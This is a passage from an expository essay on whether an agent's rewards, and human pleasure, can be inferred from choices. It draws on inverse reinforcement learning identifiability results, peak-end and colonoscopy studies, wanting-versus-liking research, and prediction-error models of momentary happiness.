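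Orseau and colleagues' test face the same difficulty, even though a goal scored better than a direct rule for some paths of the triangle. They assumed that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal, which excludes planners that minimise. The test can show that a planner and a goal give a short description of behaviour, but the degenerate pairs can contain that same description inside π. Finding the goal there would require examining the program that produces the policy, as in one of the formalisms discussed later.

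### Assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. To do this, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as approximately rational.

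Boltzmann-rationality is the most common such assumption. It rules out the possibility that Mara is minimising her rewards, and it recovers those rewards up to shaping and how they are divided between outcomes. Its weakness is that human mistakes are often systematic. If Mara means to swim every day but sleeps through half her alarms, an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality will conclude that she is indifferent between swimming and staying in bed.

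Researchers can build particular mistakes into the planner instead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and others on inferring a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Ostwald and colleagues' 2026 model has a separate parameter for slips between decision and action. They checked it with recovery simulations, generating artificial choices from known parameters and seeing whether fitting the model returned the same values.

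A check like this would show that a researcher can't tell from how often Mara swims whether she chose bed or slept through her alarm on the other mornings, and so can't tell how much she prefers the lake. But the simulations test only the planners that the researcher included, so if none of them are minimisers, the check can't rule out that Mara is one.

### Other environments and other discount rates

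Another remedy is to observe the same person in different environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity due to notation, such as scale, from ambiguity due to too little variety in the environments tested. An observer who can choose any environment can remove the second kind, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

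Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much a single environment leaves open. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function has n × k numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities per situation, because they must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each situation, and these turn out to be the values. For any assignment of values v, however absurd, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy:

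reward(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next situation)

Here λ measures how noisy the agent is. A modeller could declare that standing in the lake has a value of −1,000 to Mara, and the formula would give rewards consistent with that value.

Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount rate can remove this freedom. Suppose an impatient Mara counts the next step's reward at half its value. With the original rewards, swimming gives her −2 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so she stays in bed. If the water is instead worth +2 and the stove +1, swimming gives 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so she swims. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the policy under two discount rates or in two environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided the two cases differ enough in how actions lead to later situations. Finding the constant requires directly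 observing the reward or value in at least one situation.

Changing the environment without changing patience does less to distinguish reward functions than this suggests, because the theorem attaches each reward to an action, whatever the action leads to. Suppose that both the −2 and the extra 4 belong to setting out for the lake, and that a gate on the path is sometimes locked, in which case nothing more happens. With the original rewards, Mara sets out if the chance of a locked gate is below 40%. With the extra 4, she sets out even when the gate is certain to be locked, since +2 beats bed, so the two reward functions lead to different choices. But if the extra 4 comes only from being in the water, she never receives it on locked mornings, and both reward functions lead to the same choices again. By the theorem of Ng and colleagues, this holds in every environment, as long as her discount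 rate stays the same. This second case is the relevant one here, because feelings presumably depend on getting wet rather than on setting out.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a researcher can check by computing the rank of a matrix built from the environments and discount rates. They also found that no number of agents or environments is enough to identify the reward when some part of the situation changes by itself, unaffected by the agent's actions or by anything else. If sunshine is like this, adding 3 to the reward of every sunny morning raises the total equally for every policy, so none of Mara's choices reveal whether she enjoys it. Similarly, her choices could show how bad a headache is only if she could affect it, for example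 with a painkiller.

It isn't always necessary to recover a reward function exactly to make predictions. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward function that is wrong in some respects still yields the best policy in a new environment.

For an actual person, the main obstacle is the assumption that the reward stays fixed while the rest varies. We can't observe a second Mara with the same feelings and less patience. She may be more impatient when she is tired, but the water may also feel colder then. The theorems also assume that the observer knows her discount rate and noise level, and small errors in these estimates can spoil the calculation. Above all, they take the planner as given. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the ambiguity they describe remains however many environments are observed, since a Mara who minimises the reversed reward would behave exactly like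 the original in every one.

### Asking her

An observer can ask about comparisons that ordinary choices don't present. In the last row of Skalse and colleagues' table, the observer asks Mara to compare any two stretches of a morning, or even a single step with nothing at all. If she judges each stretch by its total reward and makes Boltzmann-type errors, her answers determine the reward completely, including its scale and zero. This result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. If her answers are error-free, the observer learns only how she ranks the stretches, which never reveals the scale and in some environments leaves much more undetermined.

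In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) question whether people judge stretches of experience in this way. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and choose them for her health. When people compare two stretches, they probably also count what they expect to happen afterwards.

If Mara does this, she will rate "enter the lake" at −2 + 5 = 3, because the 5 is still to come, and "stay in bed" at 1. An observer who thinks she is rating each step alone will conclude that cold water is 2 better than bed, when it is actually 3 worse. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for comparisons of single steps, the standard method of learning rewards from such answers returns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. For longer stretches, it returns a mixture of the two.

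They also show that a slight mixture can do serious damage. In their toy world, an agent can reach a highly rewarding goal only by passing through a situation with a reward of −1, and after the goal it faces a long wait in a neutral situation. If the learned reward for the unpleasant situation includes even a small part of the goal's value, and the goal is rewarding and rare enough, the agent maximizes the learned reward by staying in the unpleasant situation forever, which gives it the worst possible average of the actual reward. An assistant that learned Mara's rewards in this way might keep her in the lake.

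If we ask Mara how the water feels, without asking for a comparison, her answer is still an action, so it is already in the policy and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it. Mara could suffer by the stove and have a planner that makes her call it lovely. Her words become evidence about her rewards if we assume she knows how she feels and is trying to say so. This assumption is reasonable for most people most of the time, and much easier to defend than one about every bias in their choices. Her opinion of her own rationality is less reliable, since the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

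### Recording her brain

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner that fits Mara's choices, but her brain works in one particular way, so recordings of its activity could rule out many planners. For example, if activity before each choice tracked the merits of both options, that would count against a planner that only has "swim" built in.

Recordings of prediction errors would not show whether the water is −2 or +2. Once Mara knows what to expect, the two reward functions give the same errors: 0 at each step of a usual swim, and −5 when the stove is out. On her first ever swim, if she expects nothing, the errors are −2 and +5 with the original rewards, but +2 and +1 if the water is pleasant. However, Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with the original rewards and suitable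 starting expectations. Errors of +2 and +1 could therefore also come from a Mara who finds the water unpleasant but expects from the start that it leads to something worth 4.

A recording of value itself would be more informative. As she enters the lake on a usual morning, her value rises from 3 to 5 if the water is worth −2, and falls from 3 to 1 if it is worth +2. Researchers would have to be sure that the activity they recorded represented value and not, say, alertness. The brain-imaging studies that Niv reviews look for correlations with quantities like value, and changing the scale or zero of a quantity doesn't affect its correlations.

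The recording also wouldn't determine the sign of the utility function. Suppose a group of neurons fires faster as Mara steps into the water. In the original model, their activity represents a value that she maximises, which rises from 3 to 5. In the reversed model, she minimises a quantity that falls from −3 to −5, and their activity represents how far it is below zero. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so we would still need other evidence to tell whether she feels better when they fire.

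## What people choose and what they enjoy

Suppose a modeller has overcome all these difficulties and knows that Mara's choices weigh the cold water at −2, the stove at +5 and a morning in bed at +1. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, explain why many economists would see no need to ask how she feels as well. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, but economists gradually came to use it for the weight of an outcome in decisions. They defended leaving out feelings by arguing that feelings cannot be measured and do not need to be, because rational people who want to feel good will choose whatever feels best.

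The second argument fails for an imaginary patient with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and snatches his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. For him the toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utilities.

Healthy people remember the shock. Their choices can follow their feelings, but only through memory and expectation. Kahneman and colleagues therefore define a kind of utility for each stage.

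| Kind of utility | What it measures | How researchers find it |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | How good or bad a moment feels | Reports during the experience, or physical signs such as facial expressions |
| Remembered | How good or bad a past episode seems afterwards | Ratings after the episode |
| Predicted | How good or bad the person expects an outcome to feel | Asking beforehand |
| Decision | The weight an outcome has in choices | Observing choices |

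Choices would be enough to measure feeling if all four agreed, but there is no strong evolutionary reason to expect them to, since natural selection favours fitness rather than pleasure. For example, rats given repeated electric shocks show more fear after stronger shocks but not after longer ones.

### Choosing the longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the students put the other hand through the same 60 seconds, then kept it in for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. The warmer water was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. During both trials, they rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 with a dial. They expected a third trial, and the experimenters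 let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

The long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one plus some more, so anyone minimising pain would repeat the short one. Yet 22 of the 32 students chose the long trial, as did 24 of 37 in a repeat of the experiment without the dial. The effect is moderate, since two-thirds chose the long trial overall and random choice would give half, and the samples are small. The pattern within the first group is more persuasive, because 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

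All of the students took their hands out as soon as they could, so they weren't trying to prove how much they could bear. On average, they knew which trial had lasted longer. But most said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by what psychologists now call the *peak-end rule*. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its final moment, and they largely ignore its duration. For the 21 students whose discomfort fell, the dial averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the worst moment of both trials, the rule gives

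short trial: (8.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.5
long trial: (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45

so the long trial leaves the better memory, and people choose by memory.

Suppose Mara can leave the lake by a jetty or wade out through the shallows, which takes longer and is milder but still unpleasant. If she remembers the mornings when she waded as better, she will wade. The two routes differ only in the shallows, so a modeller inferring rewards from her choices must give the shallows a positive reward, even though every moment she spends there feels bad. This reward correctly represents her decision utility but has the wrong sign as a measure of how she feels.

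Her decision utility may also depend on whether she remembers the trials or only has descriptions of them. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people compared hypothetical profiles of a long and a short trial, and almost all of them chose the short one. The extra half-minute therefore counts in favour of a trial when people compare memories and against it when they compare descriptions. A policy can contain both choices because they belong to different rows, but a single utility function over the trials themselves cannot represent both.

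### Colonoscopies, and doubts about the rule

In a more realistic test, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 hospital patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients reported their pain every minute and later rated the whole procedure. The average of their peak pain and their pain at the end correlated at 0.67 with the later rating. Duration correlated at only 0.03, even though the procedures lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour.

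These correlations can't show that a better ending causes a better memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These extra minutes were uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients didn't know which group they were in.

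| Measure | Usual procedure | Milder ending added |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The change in memory is small but unlikely to be chance. The unadjusted difference in return rates could easily be chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings. People often return because a doctor has found something, so return rates are a noisy measure of preference. Still, the pain that patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they came back, whereas their memory of it did. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it least bad.

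The trial also raised a problem for the peak-end rule, because average pain correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 results from many studies and found a strong peak-end effect (a correlation of 0.58), but the correlation for the plain average was about as strong. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, where participants did a demanding mental task, the average, peak and final discomfort each explained part of the discomfort they remembered.

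This matters less than one might expect for inferring feelings from choices, because an average also ignores duration. Pain at level 4 has the same average whether it lasts 10 minutes or 40, though the longer episode contains four times as much pain. Alaybek and colleagues found that duration had essentially no effect on later evaluations. So psychologists may have overstated the special role of peaks and ends and still be right that people neglect duration.

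Other studies suggest that the laboratory results carry over only partly to ordinary life. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used repeated reports from 1,889 people during their daily lives. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how people later judged their well-being, but the size of the effect depended on how the researchers worded the question. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the peak-end effect weakens within about three to seven weeks, as people rely more on general knowledge about the event. It also cites a study of whole days, in which the time-weighted average feeling was the best predictor and people largely ignored how the day ended.

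All days are the same length, so a day that feels better on average also feels better in total. Memory could therefore be a good guide to which of two days felt better but a poor one to whether to prolong an experience. This is a problem for modellers, because only choices that affect how long a morning lasts can reveal where zero lies on Mara's reward scale, and people's memories are least reliable for those choices.

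### Wanting without liking

The students in the cold-water experiment at least chose what they remembered liking better. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that people and other animals can also want something they neither like at the time nor remember liking. He uses *wanting* for the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on an animal, and *liking* for the pleasurable reaction when the reward arrives. He and his colleagues measure liking in rats and mice from their facial expressions. The animals lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

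Researchers long suspected that dopamine, a chemical messenger, was the brain's pleasure signal. Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but when sugar solution reached their mouths, their faces showed normal liking. Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual around their brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than ordinary mice, but showed no more liking when they tasted it.

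Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made rats want something that hurt them. They used a laser to stimulate the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, whenever a rat came near a rod that gave it an electric shock. The rats touched the rod again and again instead of avoiding it after the first few shocks, and they pursued cues linked to it. In earlier work from the same laboratory, rats made little effort to get this stimulation on its own, which counts against the explanation that it felt good enough to make up for the pain.

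It is harder to say what these animals felt. Rats show the same basic facial reactions after surgeons have disconnected most of the brain above the brainstem, so a lick of the lips doesn't prove that a rat consciously feels pleasure. But the reactions aren't fixed reflexes to a taste, because a rat that normally gapes at salt shows signs of liking it when its body is short of salt. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the reaction and leaves them off when he means the felt pleasure.

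Researchers can ask people how much they enjoy something. Ferreri and colleagues (2019) had 27 people listen to music on three different days, once after taking each of levodopa (which the brain turns into dopamine), risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and a placebo. The participants reported more pleasure on levodopa than on risperidone, and were willing to pay more for the songs. This suggests that dopamine affects pleasure as well as wanting.

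Berridge's separation of wanting and liking could still hold, because much of the pleasure of music lies in anticipating what comes next, so the two may be hard to separate there, and because risperidone also acts on serotonin receptors. Later experiments don't settle the matter. Korb and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo before offering them food and pleasant touch. Both drugs reduced the effort people made for food, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions when the reward came, as Berridge would predict. Neither drug changed how much people said they liked the rewards. Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2023) repeated the music test with drugs that raise or block opioid activity. The drugs changed how much participants' skin sweated, but not how much pleasure they reported.

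The animal evidence for separate systems is therefore stronger than the evidence that dopamine has no part in human pleasure. The separation doesn't have to be complete to cause trouble for a model based on choice. Suppose something doubles the pull of the stove on Mara, from +5 to +10, while its warmth feels the same as ever. She now swims as long as

−2 + 10(1 − p) > 1

where p is the risk of a dead stove. Her break-even risk rises from 40% to 70%. An observer would conclude that she had come to enjoy the stove twice as much.

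Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes an extreme case, an artificial mind in which the signal from the emotional centre has its sign flipped on the way to the motivational centre. Such a mind would seek out whatever made it suffer. This example gives a physical meaning to the planner that minimises Mara's rewards, which looked like a mere change of notation. Tomasik expects human cases to be milder. A drug user who craves a dose without enjoying it often wishes the craving would stop, and asking about that wish would reveal more than only watching what the user did.

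### Preferring something other than feeling

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard argument that people wouldn't always choose whatever felt best, even if they were well informed and free of apparent mistakes such as cravings and faulty memories. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined an *experience machine* that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would think it was all really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because he thought they want to actually do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the experience alone isn't enough.

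If that is right, someone can predict their feelings perfectly and still choose the option that feels worse without making a mistake, because their utility function gives weight to things other than feeling.

The main objection is that people refuse because they prefer to keep what they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine by mistake, and whether they wanted to leave. The share who chose to stay was 46% when he said nothing about their real life, 50% when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 87% when they were really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison. People who cared above all about reality would have left in every version.

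Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar by asking them to choose for a stranger who had already spent half of their time in such a machine. Most of his participants refused the machine in a version close to Nozick's, but opinion about the stranger was split almost evenly. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them only pleasant experiences than to plug into a machine that did the same, so part of the resistance is to the machine's tanks and electrodes.

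These results weaken Nozick's argument as evidence about what makes a life good, but they do much less to restore the link between choice and feeling. People who prefer their present life, whatever it feels like, also prefer something other than feeling. In De Brigard's version with no details about the real life, about half of the students chose to leave without any assurance that they would be happier outside. A defender of the link could reply that these students found the thought of living in an illusion unpleasant. Their choices would then follow how they felt about the options when they chose, which still isn't a measure of how the outcomes would feel.

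The reversed story also shows a limit of the formal model. A utility function over histories of inputs and actions can represent a refusal to plug in, because the history of someone who plugs in includes the decision to do it. But it can't represent an objection to having been in the machine since birth, because that objection concerns a fact outside the agent boundary. The inputs and actions would be the same as in the real life that the machine imitates, so the function has to rank the two lives equally.

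### How often choice and feeling agree

Few everyday choices involve tanks or electrified rods, and a modeller could reasonably reply that choice and feeling agree often enough for practical purposes. Tomasik guesses that his own selfish preferences match his feelings about 90% of the time. Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) described pairs of options to more than 2,000 people and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with 6 hours. Across all the pairs, the two answers agreed 83% of the time.

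People were systematically more likely to choose the higher income than to expect it to make them happier, and they gave extra weight to things like a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness when choosing. Those choices were hypothetical, but for a 2014 paper the same four economists surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospitals for specialist training. The trade-offs implied by those rankings again differed substantially from those implied by the students' expected happiness. Prestige, for example, counted for more in the rankings.

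Both studies compare choice with predicted feeling, and predictions can be wrong. According to Kahneman and Sugden (2005), people underestimate how much they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about when they make the prediction. If Mara considers buying a house by the lake, she will probably picture the view. A year later she may hardly notice it, and how she feels in the morning will depend more on how well she slept.

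Mistakes of this kind reduce the overall agreement between choice and feeling. Suppose people choose what they expect to feel better 83% of the time, and their expectations are right in 80% of cases. If the two kinds of departure are independent, the option they choose is the one that feels better in

0.83 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.20 ≈ 70%

of cases, counting those in which the two cancel out. The 80% is invented, since nobody has a general figure for how often such predictions are right, but any realistic number would bring the result below 83%.

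The gaps between what people choose and what they enjoy are partly predictable. Choice is likely to be a good guide to feeling when the outcome is brief and familiar, comes soon after the decision, and has little effect on status or other people, as when someone chooses between two flavours of ice cream. Choice is likely to be a poor guide when people decide how long to continue something unpleasant, act on a craving set off by a cue, or choose a career or a house, which they will get used to. A modeller who knows the direction of an error can allow for it, but needs a separate measure of feeling, such as reports made at the time, to find its size.

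A high rate of agreement between choices and feelings is also weak evidence that the numbers in a utility function measure feeling accurately. Take the Mara who feels the cold as −4 but counts only half of it when she decides. If the risk of a dead stove is p, her expected feeling from a swim is −4 + 5(1 − p) = 1 − 5p, which is worse than a morning in bed at any risk above zero. She swims anyway whenever the risk is below 40%, and correctly stays in bed whenever it is higher. If the risk is above 40% on nine mornings out of ten, her choices will agree with her feelings 90% of the time, even though the model counts the cold water as only half as bad as it feels.

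## Which quantity in a learning model could stand for pleasure

If Mara's choices don't reliably show how she feels, a modeller could look instead at the quantities inside the learning process that produces them. Reward, value and prediction error are the obvious candidates, and the account of her usual swim would be very different depending on which one the modeller used.

If pleasure is reward, she dislikes the lake (−2) and enjoys the stove (+5). If pleasure is value, which goes from 3 to 5 to 0, she feels best while standing in the cold lake and neutral once she is warm. If pleasure is prediction error, which is 0 at both steps, nothing that morning feels good or bad to her.

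Reward matches common sense best here, but the other two aren't absurd. Value resembles the pleasure of looking forward to something, and prediction error resembles delight and disappointment. Suppose the water is unexpectedly mild one morning, so that getting in has a reward of 0. The first prediction error is then

0 + 5 − 3 = +2

If pleasure is reward, she now feels neutral as she gets into the water. If it is value, getting in feels the same as on any other morning, because the stove is still to come. She feels good as she gets in only if pleasure is prediction error.

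### What each quantity ignores

Several sets of rewards lead Mara to the same choices, so it matters which quantities stay the same when one set replaces another. This table shows the quantities at the moment she enters the mild water, using the values she would have learned under each set of rewards.

| Change to her rewards | Reward | Value before | Value after | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
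| None | 0 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| 10 less at every step | −10 | −17 | −5 | +2 |
| Shaping: 4 more on entering the water, 4 less on leaving it | +4 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Every reward doubled | 0 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Every sign reversed, with a planner that minimises | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 |

Shaping has no effect on the prediction error because it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers the value of each situation by Φ, so the two changes cancel:

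[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Subtracting a constant from every reward also cancels out of the prediction error, as long as nothing changes the number of steps in the morning. If a neighbour unexpectedly stops Mara on her way to the stove, adding a step with a reward of 0, the prediction error is 0 + 5 − 5 = 0 with the original rewards. With 10 subtracted from every reward, it is −10 − 5 + 5 = −10.

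A modeller who chooses prediction error therefore doesn't have to decide whether the cold water is worth −2 or +2, which Mara's choices could not settle. The modeller still needs other evidence for the scale and the sign. But the Mara on the second row, whose rewards are negative all her life, has the same prediction errors as the original. If one of them is miserable and the other isn't, prediction error doesn't capture the difference.

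### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at each step as

happiness = r + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h)

where h is the history before the step, h′ is the history after it, and V̂ is the agent's own estimate of value, which may be wrong. The agent is happy if the result is positive and unhappy if it is negative. Daswani and Leike leave aside whether the agent experiences anything. They also equate pleasure with reward, so happiness in their sense is something other than pleasure.

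One of their examples is Mary, an airline passenger who gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, so the part of her happiness they call the *payout* is positive. But her expectations for the future collapse, so the other part, the *good news*, is strongly negative. Overall she is unhappy, although the drink gave her pleasure.

They wanted a definition that met four requirements:

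- Scaling: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, should make no difference.
- Subjectivity: happiness should depend only on information the agent has.
- Commensurability: it should be possible to tell which of two agents is happier.
- Agreement: the definition should fit experimental data about people.

Prediction error fully meets the second requirement but only partly meets the first. Once the agent has relearned its values, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its happiness, but doubling the rewards doubles its happiness while keeping the same sign. Because happiness depends on the scale of the rewards, its size can't be compared between agents. Daswani and Leike don't find this surprising, since the utilities of different agents usually aren't comparable either. An agent can judge another's situation by its own expectations, but then two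 agents might each conclude that the other is happier.

The definition has some odd consequences. An agent with accurate expectations has an average happiness of zero, however good or bad its life is. If Mara knows that the stove lights on 80% of mornings, her value in the water is 4. A lit stove then gives a prediction error of +1, a dead one gives −4, and the average is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0

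Daswani and Leike connect this with the *hedonic treadmill*, people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after a major life change. They admit that the definition doesn't explain why the usual level differs between people.

Adding up prediction errors over time gives an equally strange result. Without discounting, the intermediate value estimates cancel, and the sum for a morning is its total reward minus the value on waking. The usual swim gives 3 − 3 = 0, and the mild one gives 5 − 3 = 2. The sum over a whole life would measure how far the life exceeded expectations, so a comfortable life and a painful one would both score zero if they went as expected. Utilitarians who want to measure well-being by adding up moments could not use this sum.

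An agent can also be happy forever by refusing to learn. If γ is 0.9, the worst possible reward is −2 and the agent's estimate of value stays fixed at −30, its happiness at each step is

r + 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = r + 3

which is positive even in cold water. Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent wouldn't act sensibly. In another of their examples, a pessimist never tries an action with an unpleasant first step, and its happiness stays at zero. An optimist tries it, is unhappy for one step, and is then happy for many steps while its estimates catch up with its good fortune. A defender could limit the definition to agents that correct their expectations, as people mostly do. But then whether a moment is a happy one would depend on what the agent does with the information afterwards.

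### What people report while gambling

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested whether people's reported happiness follows quantities like these. In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they used a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

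happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current one, t. CR is the certain amount, if the person chose it. If they chose the gamble, EV is its average payout and RPE is the actual payout minus that average. The forgetting factor γ averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline, and the other three weights were positive on average.

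On average, the equation explained about 47% of the variation in a person's happiness ratings. The participants' money grew from £20 to about £28.50, but their happiness did not rise. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance.

The weights also show how much expectations matter. A gamble contributes

w₂ × EV + w₃ × (payout − EV) = w₃ × payout − (w₃ − w₂) × EV

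If w₂ and w₃ were equal, the expected value (EV) would cancel out and only the payout would count. Daswani and Leike quote weights of w₂ = 0.35 and w₃ = 0.80 from the laboratory data, which give 0.80 × payout − 0.45 × EV. With these weights, high expectations reduce the happiness that a win brings, but by less than the win adds. For example, a payout of 2 adds 1.6 to happiness if the gamble's average was 0, and 1.15 if it was 1.

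Rutledge and colleagues tested other explanations in two more laboratory experiments. People might have been reporting only how much money they thought they had won, so in one experiment the researchers showed 22 new participants their running total throughout, and the equation still held. In the other, with 21 people, they hid the outcome of about half the gambles. A higher expected value made people happier even when they never learned the result, which suggests that looking forward to a reward is pleasant in itself.

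They then put a shorter version into a phone app, where 18,420 unpaid players made 30 choices and rated their happiness 12 times. When the researchers divided the players into 92 groups, all three weights were positive in every group. So the pattern is reliable, but it is less clear that prediction error explains it better than reward does.

Daswani and Leike tested their own definition on the same phone data, after removing players whose ratings never changed. It explained 41% of the variation for the median player, compared with 47% for Rutledge and colleagues' equation and 46% for a plain sum of recent rewards. Their definition was at a disadvantage because they had not fitted any weights to human ratings. They call the result inconclusive because the average reward in the game was close to zero, so subtracting what people expected changed very little. The laboratory experiment with hidden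 outcomes separates prediction errors from payouts slightly better, and there the equation explained 43% with prediction errors and 39% with payouts instead.

### Later tests

Vanhasbroeck and colleagues repeated the study in a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021). They mostly confirmed the original results, according to FORRT's entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* in an online atlas of replications.

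Other experiments found influences on happiness that the original equation leaves out. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that a partner's winnings also affected people's happiness, and that unequal outcomes lowered it on average, even for the person who got more. In the two studies in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, the participant's own latest reward accounted for 16% and 20% of the variation in happiness, and the partner's for 5% and 6%. A model of Mara's mood might therefore need to include what happens to her neighbour as well as what happens to her.

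A more serious revision concerns which prediction error matters. People could see the odds in the original task, but in Blain and Rutledge (2020), *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, 75 people bet on one of two racing cars and had to learn from experience which car won more often. The game set the prize for each car at random and displayed it before the choice. If a participant thinks a car has a 70% chance of winning and it wins, the error in the probability is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 whatever the prize, but the reward prediction error is 3 points for a prize of 10 and 24 points for a prize of 80.

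Happiness followed the error in the probability much more closely than the reward prediction error, both when the better car stayed the same and when it changed every 20 races. People considered the size of the prize when choosing, but it had little bearing on how they felt afterwards. Blain and Rutledge suggest that happiness depends on what is relevant to learning. Mara's mood would then depend much more on whether a stove of unknown reliability lights than on how hot it gets. However, winning a race may please people for its own sake, and points in a game are a weak test of whether the size of a reward would matter to someone in a cold lake.

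*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating explanations whose predictions overlap. Suppose one more dollar of reward raises a person's rating by 5 points and one more dollar of expected reward lowers it by 2. Prediction error alone would make these effects equal and opposite, so it can account for 2 of the 5 points, which leaves 3 for reward itself. Parr and colleagues also included counterfactual comparison, the difference between what people got and what the other option would have given them. This table shows how much of the total pattern each explanation accounted for.

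| Explanation | Study 1 (101 people), asked how they felt at the moment | Study 2 (191 people), asked how a choice or outcome made them feel |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 18% | 71% |
| Prediction error | 50% | 4% |
| Counterfactual comparison | 24% | 9% |

All three contributed in both studies, but their shares changed greatly. The researchers had expected the second question to draw attention to the reward. The games also differed, because payouts in study 2 were always plus or minus $2, so the wording may not explain the whole change. Either way, a modeller who used only one study would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

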